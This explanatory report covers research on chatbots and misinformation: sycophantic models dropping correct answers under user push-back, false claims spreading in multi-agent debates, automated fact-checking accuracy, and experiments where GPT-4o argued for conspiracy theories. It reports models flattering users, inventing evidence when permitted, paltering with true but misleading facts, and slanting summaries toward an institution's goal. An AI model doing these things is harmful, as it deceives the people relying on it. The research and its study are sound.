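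Unlike most audits, the NPR test compared chatbots with what users would otherwise have read, which matters because a chatbot that repeats some falsehoods may still be better than those sources.

### Giving way when the user insists

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user. A common explanation, described in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), is that companies train models partly on people's approval, which a model can earn by agreeing with someone as well as by being accurate. The reward model for persuasion had a similar weakness because it favoured whatever had changed people's opinions.

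Researchers from UNESCO and UCL tested whether 15 models would abandon correct answers to climate questions when challenged. They first simply disagreed with the model, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented fabricated evidence. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. All 15 models abandoned some correct answers, and some accepted the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

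About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all the chatbots' answers. Suppose a model begins with 90 correct answers out of 100 and its accuracy falls by 33 points. If no wrong answers became right, 33 answers changed, about 26 of them at the first disagreement. The other 57 correct answers stayed the same even after the fabricated evidence.

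Those early reversals are the most worrying part of the result, because a user who writes "I don't think that's right" has given the model no new information about the climate, whereas a convincing but fake study at least looks like evidence.

News accounts of the study do not name the 15 models, so its figures can't be matched to particular versions. A University of Arizona study in *Scientific Reports* identifies its models, but they are much older. Kelley lists them in *Study*, the university's own account, as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini; DeepSeek-R1; Meta's Llama-3-70B; Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

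The Arizona researchers repeated the same false statement throughout a conversation, such as "a square has five sides." Hedrih (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* that the seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics, perhaps because their training data covered those topics less.

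These rates are per response, so they aren't directly comparable with UNESCO's, which look far higher. If a model affirms a falsehood in 12.3% of its responses, and its responses are independent, the chance that it will do so at least once in ten responses is about 73%. At a rate of 0.08%, the chance is below 1%. In practice, each response depends on the conversation so far, so the responses aren't independent.

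Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again. Kelley reports that the researchers call this "reverberation". A user who stops asking after the model has accepted the statement will come away with support for a false belief, even if the model rejected it a minute earlier.

Changing an answer is sometimes right. When the researchers gave models a second chance to correct their errors, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did so every time. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on a test that challenges only correct ones, but it would also keep all its mistakes. A good audit therefore needs to challenge both right and wrong answers.

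*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) first tests models on questions in six languages without any pressure. This baseline separates cases in which a model later abandons a correct answer from cases in which it defers to the user because it lacked the correct answer to begin with. On one set of questions, the rate of abandoning correct answers averaged 49% for a Llama model, 35% for a Qwen model and 21% for a GPT model.

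The Qwen model's rate of giving way ranged from 64% in English to 10% in Japanese, so a model can give way more often in a language it handles well. Better training data could help a model that can't produce the right answer, but it would do little for one that gives the right answer and then abandons it.

Chatbots may repeat falsehoods even when the user has not argued for them. The Nerve describes a test in which investigators from the campaign group Global Witness introduced themselves to chatbots as one of two invented people. "April Peters" liked scientists and believed mainstream news, while "Harry Smith" disliked scientists, thought vaccines were dangerous and trusted online influencers. Chatbots gave Harry climate denial content, although his introduction did not mention the climate. People who distrust good sources may therefore get worse information than audits with neutral questions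 would suggest.

### When one model misleads others

Some systems, such as ARGSBASE, let several models discuss a question, and one model may have read a page with false claims that the others have not. Becker, Wahle and colleagues studied this situation in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, none of which was instructed to deceive.

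The researchers used a language model to write 10,278 misleading passages for 1,142 questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality. They first gave these passages to a single model. A false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, while irrelevant passages usually lowered it by at most six. Passages written as plain false statements misled the models about as much as those written as propaganda or clickbait.

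The researchers then had three copies of a model debate each question. To test whether the discussion itself helped, they compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies that answered independently. The same number of copies were given the false passage in both cases.

A simplified example shows why even a silent vote offers some protection. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time normally and 30% of the time after reading a false passage, and that errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is then right:

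- 90% of the time if none has read the passage;
- 74% of the time if one has;
- 43% of the time if two have.

Misinformation lowers the score of a model answering alone by 50 points. When one copy in a group of three is misinformed, the group's score falls by 16 points, because the other two can outvote it.

When only one of the three copies had been given the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On moral questions, debate was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points when the group decided by voting, because the misinformed copy sometimes persuaded the others. When two or all three copies had been given the passage, debate often helped, by up to 24 points.

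Misinformed copies caused between 0.17 and 0.53 switches per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for the others. They caused more because they disagreed much more often, which gave them more chances to win other copies over. Each disagreement with a misinformed copy was no more likely to make another copy switch than a disagreement with a copy that had read nothing.

True information also spread. On the common-sense questions, giving one copy a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one copy a false passage did only 25% to 28% of the damage. With voting, a one-sentence warning that the extra text might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy, without significantly reducing accuracy when the text was true.

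The debates used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, so they show the effect of fairly strong misinformation. The copies that had not read a false passage could still rely on what they had learned in training. With a popular myth, all three copies might have learned the same falsehood in training, and then none of them would have a correct answer.

Giving the models different backgrounds does not necessarily solve this. *Persuasion at Play* (2026) had models play people from different demographic groups and found that the groups could behave like echo chambers and become more polarised. The groups' ability to judge misinformation differed by up to 15 percentage points.

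### Why audits disagree, and what they leave out

Audits of sycophancy measure different behaviours, so the same chatbot can rank best in one and worst in another. Ye and colleagues give the example of Gemini, which SycEval ranks as the most sycophantic model and ELEPHANT ranks as the least. SycEval tests whether models give in to a user's objections on factual questions, while ELEPHANT looks at behaviour such as excessive validation when people ask for personal advice. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, though the experts disagreed about which behaviour counts.

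Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 examined chatbots that openly adopted a user's factual error, while only 11 examined chatbots that carried on without correcting one. Failing to correct an error matters for popular arguments because many of them contain a false premise that the user takes for granted. If someone asks for arguments against wind farms "since they use more energy than they produce", a chatbot can list accurate points without correcting the false premise.

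The choice of questions matters just as much. In two projects, Full Fact found few problems with central misinformation on established civic subjects but dozens of errors on fresh rumours. Graders can also affect the result. The Arizona researchers ranked DeepSeek-R1 the easiest model to persuade, mostly because it tended to reply sarcastically and they could not reliably tell what those replies meant.

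Auditors usually choose questions that they expect to cause trouble, so a failure rate says little about how often ordinary users meet the failure. That also depends on what they ask:

share of conversations with the failure = share that raise such a claim × failure rate

If one conversation in 200 raised a false claim like those in NewsGuard's test, and the chatbot repeated it 28% of the time, it would repeat a falsehood in 0.14% of conversations. Any one user would rarely see this, but a service with ten million conversations a day would repeat a falsehood in about 14,000 of them. The one-in-200 rate is an assumption, and audits provide no way to check it.

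Companies could measure how often their chatbots repeat or accept popular falsehoods because they can study real conversations. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. A program classified 9% of them as sycophantic. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Because the analysis covered advice, these figures do not measure how often Claude accepts factual errors.

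Audits also grade the answer without measuring what the user believes afterwards. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often hide a correction among phrases that sound like agreement, in several languages. In a study with 300 paid participants, the structure and wording of the correction were related to how well it changed people's beliefs. A careful grader could mark an answer with a hidden correction as accurate even if a user who skims it concludes that the chatbot agreed.

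## Tests of automated fact-checking: why checking every argument is hard

Because models sometimes repeat or accept popular falsehoods, a developer may want software to check each argument before a user reads it. Most fact-checking programs now use a language model to compare claims with documents or search results. The best ones catch most false claims when they have the right document, but they also reject many true ones.

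### The procedure, step by step

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which describes a yearly contest for fact-checking software, lists five standard tasks: finding claims worth checking, looking for an existing fact-check, finding evidence, verifying the claim and writing a justification. For a chatbot, the procedure would be:

1. Split the text into separate claims.
2. Keep the claims that evidence could settle.
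3. Search for evidence, including earlier fact-checks.
4. Rate each claim as supported, refuted or undecided.
5. Block, correct or rewrite the argument if a claim fails.

A ChangeMyView post that Alshomary and Wachsmuth use as an example shows what can go wrong. The poster believes that buying meat encourages animal abuse. The post begins, "All meat, to my knowledge, is obtained by raising animals in cramped quarters", and the poster adds that farmers slaughter the animals as soon as they are fully grown. The poster makes an exception for hunting, because a hunted animal has lived undisturbed and dies more humanely than it would in nature. But hunting takes too much time, skill and money to supply most meat.

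Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had a model break each sentence into single claims, replace pronouns with names, and restore missing times, causes and comparisons. The model then added unstated assumptions and revised each claim so that someone could verify it. Mistakes at this stage change what the program checks. If the program separates the post's first sentence from the exception for hunting, it will check a broader claim than the poster made. If it drops the comparison with nature, it will check only whether hunters kill humanely.

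**Selecting.** Evidence can show how much meat comes from hunting. The conclusion is harder to classify, because "abuse" is partly a moral judgement. A program that discards the conclusion as an opinion also discards the factual question of whether buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals.

**Searching.** A search for meat and cramped quarters will find campaign groups, industry websites and statistics that may cover only one country.

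**Rating.** The word "all" makes the first claim false, because some farmers keep their animals on pasture. The claim about slaughter is also false for most chickens raised for meat, which farmers slaughter at several weeks old, before they are fully grown. Correcting that mistake would strengthen the poster's argument, so a false claim in an argument doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong.

**Acting.** Blocking the argument would also remove the accurate point about hunting. Changing "all" to "most" would keep that point, but the program would then need evidence for "most". A rewrite can also introduce new errors. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 ranking of models that summarise a supplied document. The latest models from four leading companies added claims unsupported by the document, at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

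### Why small error rates add up

Suppose a conversation contains 12 checkable claims, each true with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all 12 are true is 0.95^12, or about 0.54, so about 46% of such conversations would contain at least one false claim.

Now suppose a program checks 10,000 such claims, of which 5% are false, and is right 90% of the time on both true and false claims:

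| | True claims | False claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Flagged as false | 950 | 450 | 1,400 |
| Passed as true | 8,550 | 50 | 8,600 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flags, or 32%, are correct. There are so many more true claims than false ones that a 10% error rate on the true claims produces more flags than a 90% success rate on the false ones. The general formula is:

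share of flags that are correct = f × c / (f × c + (1 − f) × w)

Here f is the share of claims that are false, c is the share of false claims the program catches, and w is the share of true claims it wrongly flags.

The usefulness of a program like this depends on what happens to the claims it flags. If the chatbot silently drops them, only 0.6% of the remaining claims are false. A conversation of 12 claims that passed would contain a falsehood about 7% of the time instead of 46%. However, the chatbot would also drop about one true claim for every 12 claims checked. If the program instead shows each flag to the user or sends it to an expert, two out of three warnings are false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false alarms waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker.

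### How accurate current checkers are

Hobbs and Hinson tested their program, GauntletScore, which combines the judgements of three models, on 29,320 claims from 11 collections. Each claim was paired with a document that might support it. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the program accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing would score 50%. GauntletScore scored 79.5%, level with the best program on the public ranking. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells it, but they released its answers so that anyone can recalculate the score.

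On average, the program accepted 82% of supported claims and caught 77% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would catch 386 of the 500 falsehoods in the example above and wrongly flag about 1,720 true claims, so only 18% of its flags would be correct. On the largest of the 11 collections, where about 8% of the claims were unsupported, it caught 91% of the unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 15% of the supported ones, so about one flag in three was correct.

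The program was most reliable when its first two models both found a claim supported with high confidence. These verdicts were correct 98.7% of the time, but they covered only one claim in five, so a chatbot limited to such claims could say much less.

In these tests, the fact-checker received the document and only had to judge whether it supported the claim. Niwa and colleagues instead collected two chatbot answers to each of 85 questions about misleading information from Japanese social media, using models released in 2024 or earlier. The answers averaged 11.3 claims each. Three professional annotators searched approved websites for evidence on each claim and found 49% supported, 13% refuted and 29% undecidable. The other 9% were opinions or other statements that evidence could not settle.

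The researchers then had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 rate the checkable claims using the same page as the annotators. GPT-5.1 agreed with the annotators 74% of the time and Sonnet 5 75%. On claims that directly answered the user's question, agreement fell to 71% for GPT-5.1 and 67% for Sonnet 5. The difference between these claims and supplementary ones was statistically significant only for Sonnet 5. An error in the direct answer usually matters more than one in a supplementary claim, so average accuracy can make a checker look more useful than it is.

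A developer could block the undecidable claims, but that would remove almost a third of the checkable claims in these answers, probably including many true ones. If the developer lets them through, the chatbot will still make claims nobody has verified. Models differ greatly in how often they decline to decide. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* and found that GPT-4o was the most accurate but declined to classify 43% of the claims.

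Larger models do not necessarily solve the problem. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested four freely available models on 300 real claims, with the evidence already collected. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) got 186 claims right. A version three times the size got only 156 right, mainly because it more often answered that there was too little information. Asking the smaller model five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and taking the majority verdict raised its score to 196.

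The researchers also tried a more elaborate procedure, in which models collected quotations for and against a claim and another model audited them. On its own, the procedure judged 153 to 164 claims correctly, depending on which models filled the roles. When the researchers used it only to override a single model's verdict, it corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

### Recent events, smaller languages and disputed science

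Evidence about a new event may not exist yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025, which a model wrote and people verified. About a third of the claims were real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. GPT-5.2 classified 48% correctly with evidence from at least three days before the event, 76% with evidence up to the day of the event, and 77% with evidence up to three days afterwards.

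The first of these tests is partly unfair, because nobody could have known the answer in advance. Xu and colleagues also scored the models with "ambiguous" counted as correct when the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5.2's score on the earliest evidence then rose to 81%, but a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%.

Accuracy can also depend heavily on language. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models from 2024 false claims together with fact-checking articles, after removing the sentences that gave away the verdict. The table shows how often the models correctly rejected the claims:

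| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 58% |
| German | 71% | 64% |
| Greek | 25% | 47% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64% | 51% |
| Romanian | 18% | 34% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 51% | 43% |

Translation helped, especially for Llama, but it did not close the gap with English. The test included no true claims, so it did not measure how often the models reject them. Larger and newer models may do better in Greek and Romanian.

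Shah then altered details in the evidence. Changing 70% of the sentences most relevant to the claim cut Llama's accuracy in English from 80% to 17%. Deleting the most relevant sentences reduced accuracy less than altering them. A competent checker can therefore still approve a falsehood if someone has planted misleading pages for it to find.

Automated checkers can also fail to recognise that the evidence on a claim is mixed. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, the evidence on 45 of the 300 claims pointed both ways. The small Qwen model recognised this for seven of them, and no other model working alone did so for more than one. Claims about diet, or about how fees affect enrolment, often have studies on both sides, so a checker may declare one side right when it should report that the evidence conflicts.

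A checker can also reach the right verdict for different reasons than an expert would. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) compares how people and models reason when they check scientific claims. GPT-5's reasoning matched the human fact-checkers' in 19% of 158 cases, although 82% of its reasoning was acceptable. There is often more than one good objection to a false scientific claim, but someone who sees only the verdict can't tell whether the model found one.

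### When the checker makes the same mistakes as the chatbot

A checker that learned the same popular myth as the chatbot will approve an argument that repeats the myth. In the example with 10,000 claims, a checker whose errors were unrelated to the chatbot's missed 50 of the 500 falsehoods. If it shared enough of the chatbot's misconceptions to miss half the falsehoods, it would miss 250, but its overall accuracy would fall only from 90% to 88%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice.

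Pavlíček and colleagues cite a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. In their own earlier experiment, one model filled every role in the auditing procedure. The procedure was wrong about 22 of 100 claims, and the same model working alone was also wrong about all 22. In the later experiment, using an auditor from another company did not make the errors more independent.

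The persuasion studies that used GPT-4o to rate claims by other OpenAI models had the same weakness, although web search and a comparison with professional fact-checkers reduced it. Models given evidence sometimes still rely on what they learned in training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can settle many claims from memory, and that their accuracy depends on how additional information is presented. Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the evidence for each claim with passages about other claims. The models and procedures they tested this way still gave a definite verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims.

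Web search can also make fact-checking circular if the checker treats a claim's popularity as evidence, because a myth that appears on thousands of pages will dominate the search results. Niwa and colleagues reduced this risk by accepting evidence from only 1,397 web domains, including those of government bodies, universities, news organisations and listed companies. Such a list excludes anonymous sites and fake news networks, but a respectable newspaper can still print the myth about body heat and hats.

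### PersuaBot: replacing false claims instead of deleting them

PersuaBot builds fact-checking into a chatbot that persuades. Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval*, designed it to keep a model's persuasive strategy while replacing any claims it could not support. In one example, the chatbot is asking for donations to Save the Children:

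1. A model drafts a reply about Maria, a girl who returned to school thanks to the charity.
2. The program divides the reply into parts and labels the purpose of each, such as "Tell an impact story".
3. It compares the claims in each part with text from the charity's website, where it finds no support for the story about Maria.
4. It searches the website for another story that would serve the same purpose and finds Maha and Maya, two sisters injured by a landmine in Yemen.
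5. The model rewrites the whole reply using the facts the program has found.

If the search finds nothing suitable, the program drops that part of the reply. A second part of the program looks up answers to the user's questions.

Furumai and colleagues asked 160 paid participants to talk to one of four chatbots, with 40 people assigned to each. The participants rated how persuasive the chatbot was, and other workers checked its claims:

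| Chatbot | Claims supported | Persuasiveness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 without checking | 76.1% | 3.5 |
| Earlier chatbot designed to be factual | 88.8% | 3.1 |
| Earlier chatbot with prewritten strategies | 79.9% | 3.3 |

The conversations contained about three claims each. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one of three claims was unsupported would be 56% with plain GPT-3.5 and 16% with PersuaBot.

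Checking did not appear to make the chatbot less persuasive in the experiment. The evidence that it made the chatbot more persuasive is weaker, because the ratings varied widely and the difference from GPT-3.5 could be due to chance. In conversations with simulated users, PersuaBot was about as persuasive as the unmodified models. It usually had the highest share of supported claims, but the earlier factual chatbot did slightly better in some tests. None of these ratings measured whether people changed their minds or donated.

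The earlier factual chatbot simply deleted unsupported claims. When too few supported ones remained, its model sometimes made up new claims to keep the reply persuasive. PersuaBot avoided much of this by giving the model replacements for the unsupported claims.

The study checked claims against the official website of the organisation the chatbot was promoting, so a charity's exaggerated account of its own work would count as "supported". When one participant worried that the charity might misuse donations, PersuaBot answered that 85% of the charity's spending went to programme services. That figure may well be correct, but a sceptic would want an independent source. The program also did not check opinions.

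Later systems have used other sources. Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2025), in *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models*, gave a model information from the web before it wrote a counterargument. Another model rated these counterarguments as more factual, relevant and persuasive than those written without it. *R-Debater* (2025) describes a program that retrieves earlier arguments and uses them over several turns of a debate. The program was more accurate and persuasive than others built on language models.

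### Checking an argument base once or every reply live

Niwa and colleagues had three people check each claim, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. At that rate, checking all 1,288 arguments in Chalaguine and Hunter's collection before launch would cost about $29,000 if each contained three checkable claims.

Software could reduce that cost. Suppose 5% of those 3,864 claims were false and the developer used the 90% accurate program from the earlier example. It would flag about 540 claims, and people could review only those for about $4,100. They could restore the true claims and remove about 174 false ones, leaving about 19 false claims that the program missed.

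The same division of work is impractical for live replies. A chatbot that held 1,000 conversations a day, with 12 claims in each, would produce about 1,680 flags. Reviewing them would cost about $12,600 a day, and users would not wait for the results, so the software would have to decide alone.

The software itself can be cheap to run. The larger models in Xu and colleagues' test cost $3.65 to $9.27 per run, or well under a cent per claim, although they were given only page titles, sources and dates as evidence. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper on fact-checking podcasts and other spoken media, cites a small checker that came close to GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost.

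Delay is harder to avoid. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, the small Qwen model took 46 seconds per claim on a shared machine, and the auditing procedure took 111 to 299 seconds. At 46 seconds each, checking 12 claims one after another would take over nine minutes. Commercial services run faster and can check several claims at once, but the chatbots in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders normally answered in under a second. A developer could send the reply first and correct it later, but by then the user may have left.

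Live checkers also have to follow the conversation. A phrase such as "last week" or "that study" is unclear without the earlier messages. *VISTA* (2025) describes a method that uses the conversation so far to check each new reply. The method outperformed two others that did not use the conversation. But context can also mislead a model. When Niwa and colleagues added the user's question and the chatbot's full answer to the prompt, the four smaller models they tested became much more likely to call claims supported. For one model, the share rose from 54% to 93%. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less.

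DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared live search with a prepared store of fact-checks. They tested 15 models, all released by early 2025, on claims that PolitiFact had graded on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of claims of each grade that a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that grade, and has a maximum of 1. Without search or stored fact-checks, ordinary models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Live search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of the Gemini models. With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best models reached 0.90.

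That last result shows how well models can use an existing fact-check, not how well they would judge a new claim. The store included PolitiFact's verdict on every claim in the test, and the search put the right article among the first six results 98% of the time. Live search gave models some of the same help, since the GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in about 45% of their answers. A fact-check probably exists for a popular argument that people have used for years, but a model still has to match it to the user's wording. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) reports that models often do this less well outside English.

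Stored verdicts also become outdated. The correct answers to 46% of Niwa and colleagues' questions could change, for example if a company or regulator changed its policy. Each stored claim therefore needs a date and a scheduled review. If a model rewords stored arguments, the developer has to check that the new wording makes the same claims, but that is easier than checking a new argument against the whole web.

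### Context, causes, predictions and values

A checker that rates claims one at a time can miss what an argument leaves out. For example, calling an ambulance in Japan is free, but someone told only that might conclude that the whole emergency will cost nothing, when the hospital may charge for treatment. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, would pass the check for the same reason.

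The mistake in a causal argument is often an unstated inference from accurate sentences. "Winter air is cold" and "people catch more colds in winter" are both true. If a chatbot states both and leaves the user to infer that cold air causes colds, the checker has no false sentence to flag. Niwa and colleagues' method of restoring missing causal links could state the inference as a claim, but the checker would then need evidence that separates the effect of cold air from that of time spent indoors.

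A program cannot verify a prediction whose outcome has not happened yet. If a chatbot says that free tuition will force the government to raise taxes, a program can check the present cost of universities and what happened in countries that abolished fees, but it cannot establish what a future government will do. GauntletScore's ordinary reports list forecasts and opinions without rating them, so readers can at least see that nobody has confirmed them.

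Value judgements need similar treatment. If a chatbot puts a general "fact-checked" label beside an argument that the government should pay for universities, users may think the check also covered the recommendation. Labelling each factual claim separately would avoid that mistake, but it would not tell users how much weight each claim deserves in the decision.

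## Trials of telling the chatbot to argue truthfully

A developer can also try to prevent false claims, rather than catch them afterwards, by instructing the model to argue only with accurate ones. This truth instruction costs almost nothing, adds no delay and applies to every reply. It can work only if the model can identify false claims and leaves them out even when they would help its case.

The most direct evidence comes from four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers last revised their results in July 2026.

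### Two chatbots with permission to lie

Participants first described a theory they were unsure about. Common subjects included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and election fraud. They rated how likely the theory was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100. The main analysis of the first three experiments included only people who answered between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. After a conversation of up to ten messages, participants rated the theory again.

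The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without most of its safeguards, and its instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when this model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The second experiment gave the same permission to the standard GPT-4o, and belief moved by similar amounts. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards at the time did not stop an operator from using the model to promote conspiracy theories.

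Participants in both experiments rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more informative and collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more after they talked to it. A company that adjusted its chatbot based on user ratings could therefore end up favouring the more misleading version.

Encouragingly, very large changes of opinion were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory. However, arguing against a theory worked less well on people who were inclined to believe conspiracy theories in general, and they are the people who most need correcting.

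When the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, the theory was not always false. The researchers used the everyday meaning of the term, which includes cover-ups and even sightings of mysterious animals, and one group of participants chose theories about the origin of COVID-19. Some of these questions are unsettled, so the averages describe arguments for theories that were mostly doubtful but had not each been shown to be false.

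### What the instruction changed

The third experiment again used the standard GPT-4o, but with an instruction to persuade "without lying or inventing evidence". The model had to use only accurate arguments, even if the conspiracy had never happened.

| | Safeguards removed, lying allowed | Standard model, lying allowed | Standard model, truth instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief when arguing for the theory | +13.6 | Similar | About +5 |
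| Change in belief when arguing against it | −12.1 | Similar | −11.2 |
| Average accuracy of claims for the theory, out of 100 | 70 | 77 | 90 |
| Average accuracy of claims against it, out of 100 | 79 | 89 | 91 |

The accuracy scores come from software that listed the claims and checked each one against the web. In the first experiment, 19.7% of the claims for a theory scored below 40, which the researchers treated as false. With the truth instruction, the figure was 5.9%. Conversations contained about 40 claims on average, so false claims fell from roughly eight per conversation to two. Most people who talked to the chatbot with the truth instruction probably still read something false.

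Telling the chatbot to argue truthfully did not make it noticeably less persuasive when it argued against the theories, although in other studies the prompts and training that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned people to a side of the argument, but not to a chatbot with or without the truth instruction. They tested those chatbots in separate experiments, and the samples might have differed in ways that affected the results. The effect of arguing against a theory hardly changed between experiments, which makes this less likely.

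The second problem is that the earlier chatbots used for comparison had explicit permission to lie, which few legitimate operators would give. A chatbot told only to persuade might invent less, in which case telling it to argue truthfully would prevent fewer false claims.

### Refusals and weaker arguments

The truth instruction reduced the effect of arguing for a theory partly because GPT-4o did not properly argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by arguing for the theory, then argued against it as it introduced accurate facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations, even though the operator had instructed the model to raise it.

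In the other 85%, the model did as it was told but argued less effectively. A simple equation gives an estimate of how much belief rose in those conversations, if c is the average change:

5 = 0.85 × c + 0.15 × (−14.4)

This makes c roughly 8 points, compared with 13.6 in the first experiment. Weaker arguments therefore account for a drop of five or six points, and refusals for about three more. The researchers report a larger weakening, of 58%, in the conversations where the model complied, which would leave a rise of under 6 points. That is hard to reconcile with their other averages, but with either figure the model still moved people towards the theory.

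The weaker effect could also arise because the model refuses to argue for some theories and not others, which leaves a different mix of theories in the remaining conversations. To account for this, the researchers had the model write an opening reply for the opposite side of each conversation, then compared only the cases in which it did not refuse to argue either side. Arguing for the theory was still 3.2 points less effective than arguing against it.

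The difference between refusing to argue and arguing without invented evidence matters for chatbots on other subjects. Whether a model refuses depends on whether it treats the subject as one it should not promote. Removing invented evidence could weaken a false argument on any subject, if the model can identify the evidence as invented.

### How true claims lead to a false conclusion

The chatbot could still raise belief without lying because it could palter. Suppose it wants to persuade someone that NASA faked the moon landings, and makes three points:

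- The astronauts' photographs show a black sky without stars.
- The flag looks rippled, although there is no wind on the moon.
- NASA no longer has the original high-quality tapes of the first moonwalk.

All three are true, but each has an innocent explanation. The astronauts set their cameras for the brightly lit ground, so the stars were too faint to show up. A rod along the top held the flag out, and the cloth was creased from packing. NASA reused old tapes, but broadcasters kept copies of the footage. Each fact is about as likely if the landings were real as if they were fake, so none is good evidence for a hoax.

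Probability theory makes the mistake easier to see. The odds that a theory is true should change with each new fact as follows:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the fact if the theory is true / probability of the fact if it is false)

A user who thinks a hoax is as likely as not starts with odds of 1. If each fact is equally likely whether or not NASA faked the landings, each fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. But if the user doesn't know about camera settings, flag rods or reused tapes, and thinks each fact is three times as likely if NASA faked the landings, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. That is a probability of about 96%, so the user has reached a false belief by reasoning correctly from true statements.

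Leaving out evidence has a similar effect. A chatbot that argues the moon landing was a hoax has no reason to mention that observatories still bounce lasers off reflectors the astronauts left there. If that fact were 50 times as likely with a real landing as with a hoax, it would reduce the odds of a hoax from even to 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%.

The experiments suggest that this happened in practice. The researchers separately analysed the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. In these, the chatbot that argued for the theory still raised belief by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points in the first, second and third experiments. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the accurate conversations may have concerned different theories, and a conversation with a high average can still contain a few falsehoods. Still, the results show that the chatbot could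 raise belief without lying pervasively.

The instruction had asked for logical as well as factual accuracy. To prevent paltering, an operator would have to be more specific, for example by requiring the chatbot to give the usual explanation of a suspicious fact and the best evidence on the other side. This would make the chatbot less one-sided, which some operators would not want.

### Slanted summaries of the same facts

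Models can slant the truth even when nobody mentions deception. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 versions of language models on 160 scenarios about decisions such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario came with six facts that the model had to treat as true, three in favour of the decision and three against. Each model summarised the facts twice, once as neutral advice and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more customers.

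The models changed the order and wording of facts but rarely left any out. Favourable facts tended to come earlier, and a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Even in the worst case, omissions shifted the balance by about one fact in every eleven summaries.

Giannouris and colleagues scored the wording of each fact as slanted towards the goal (1), neutral (0) or slanted against it (−1). With an institutional goal, the average score rose by 0.20 for GPT-5.4, equivalent to one in five facts changing from neutral to favourable, and by 0.30 for DeepSeek v4 when it reasoned before answering. The researchers did not measure whether the slant led anyone to make a worse decision.

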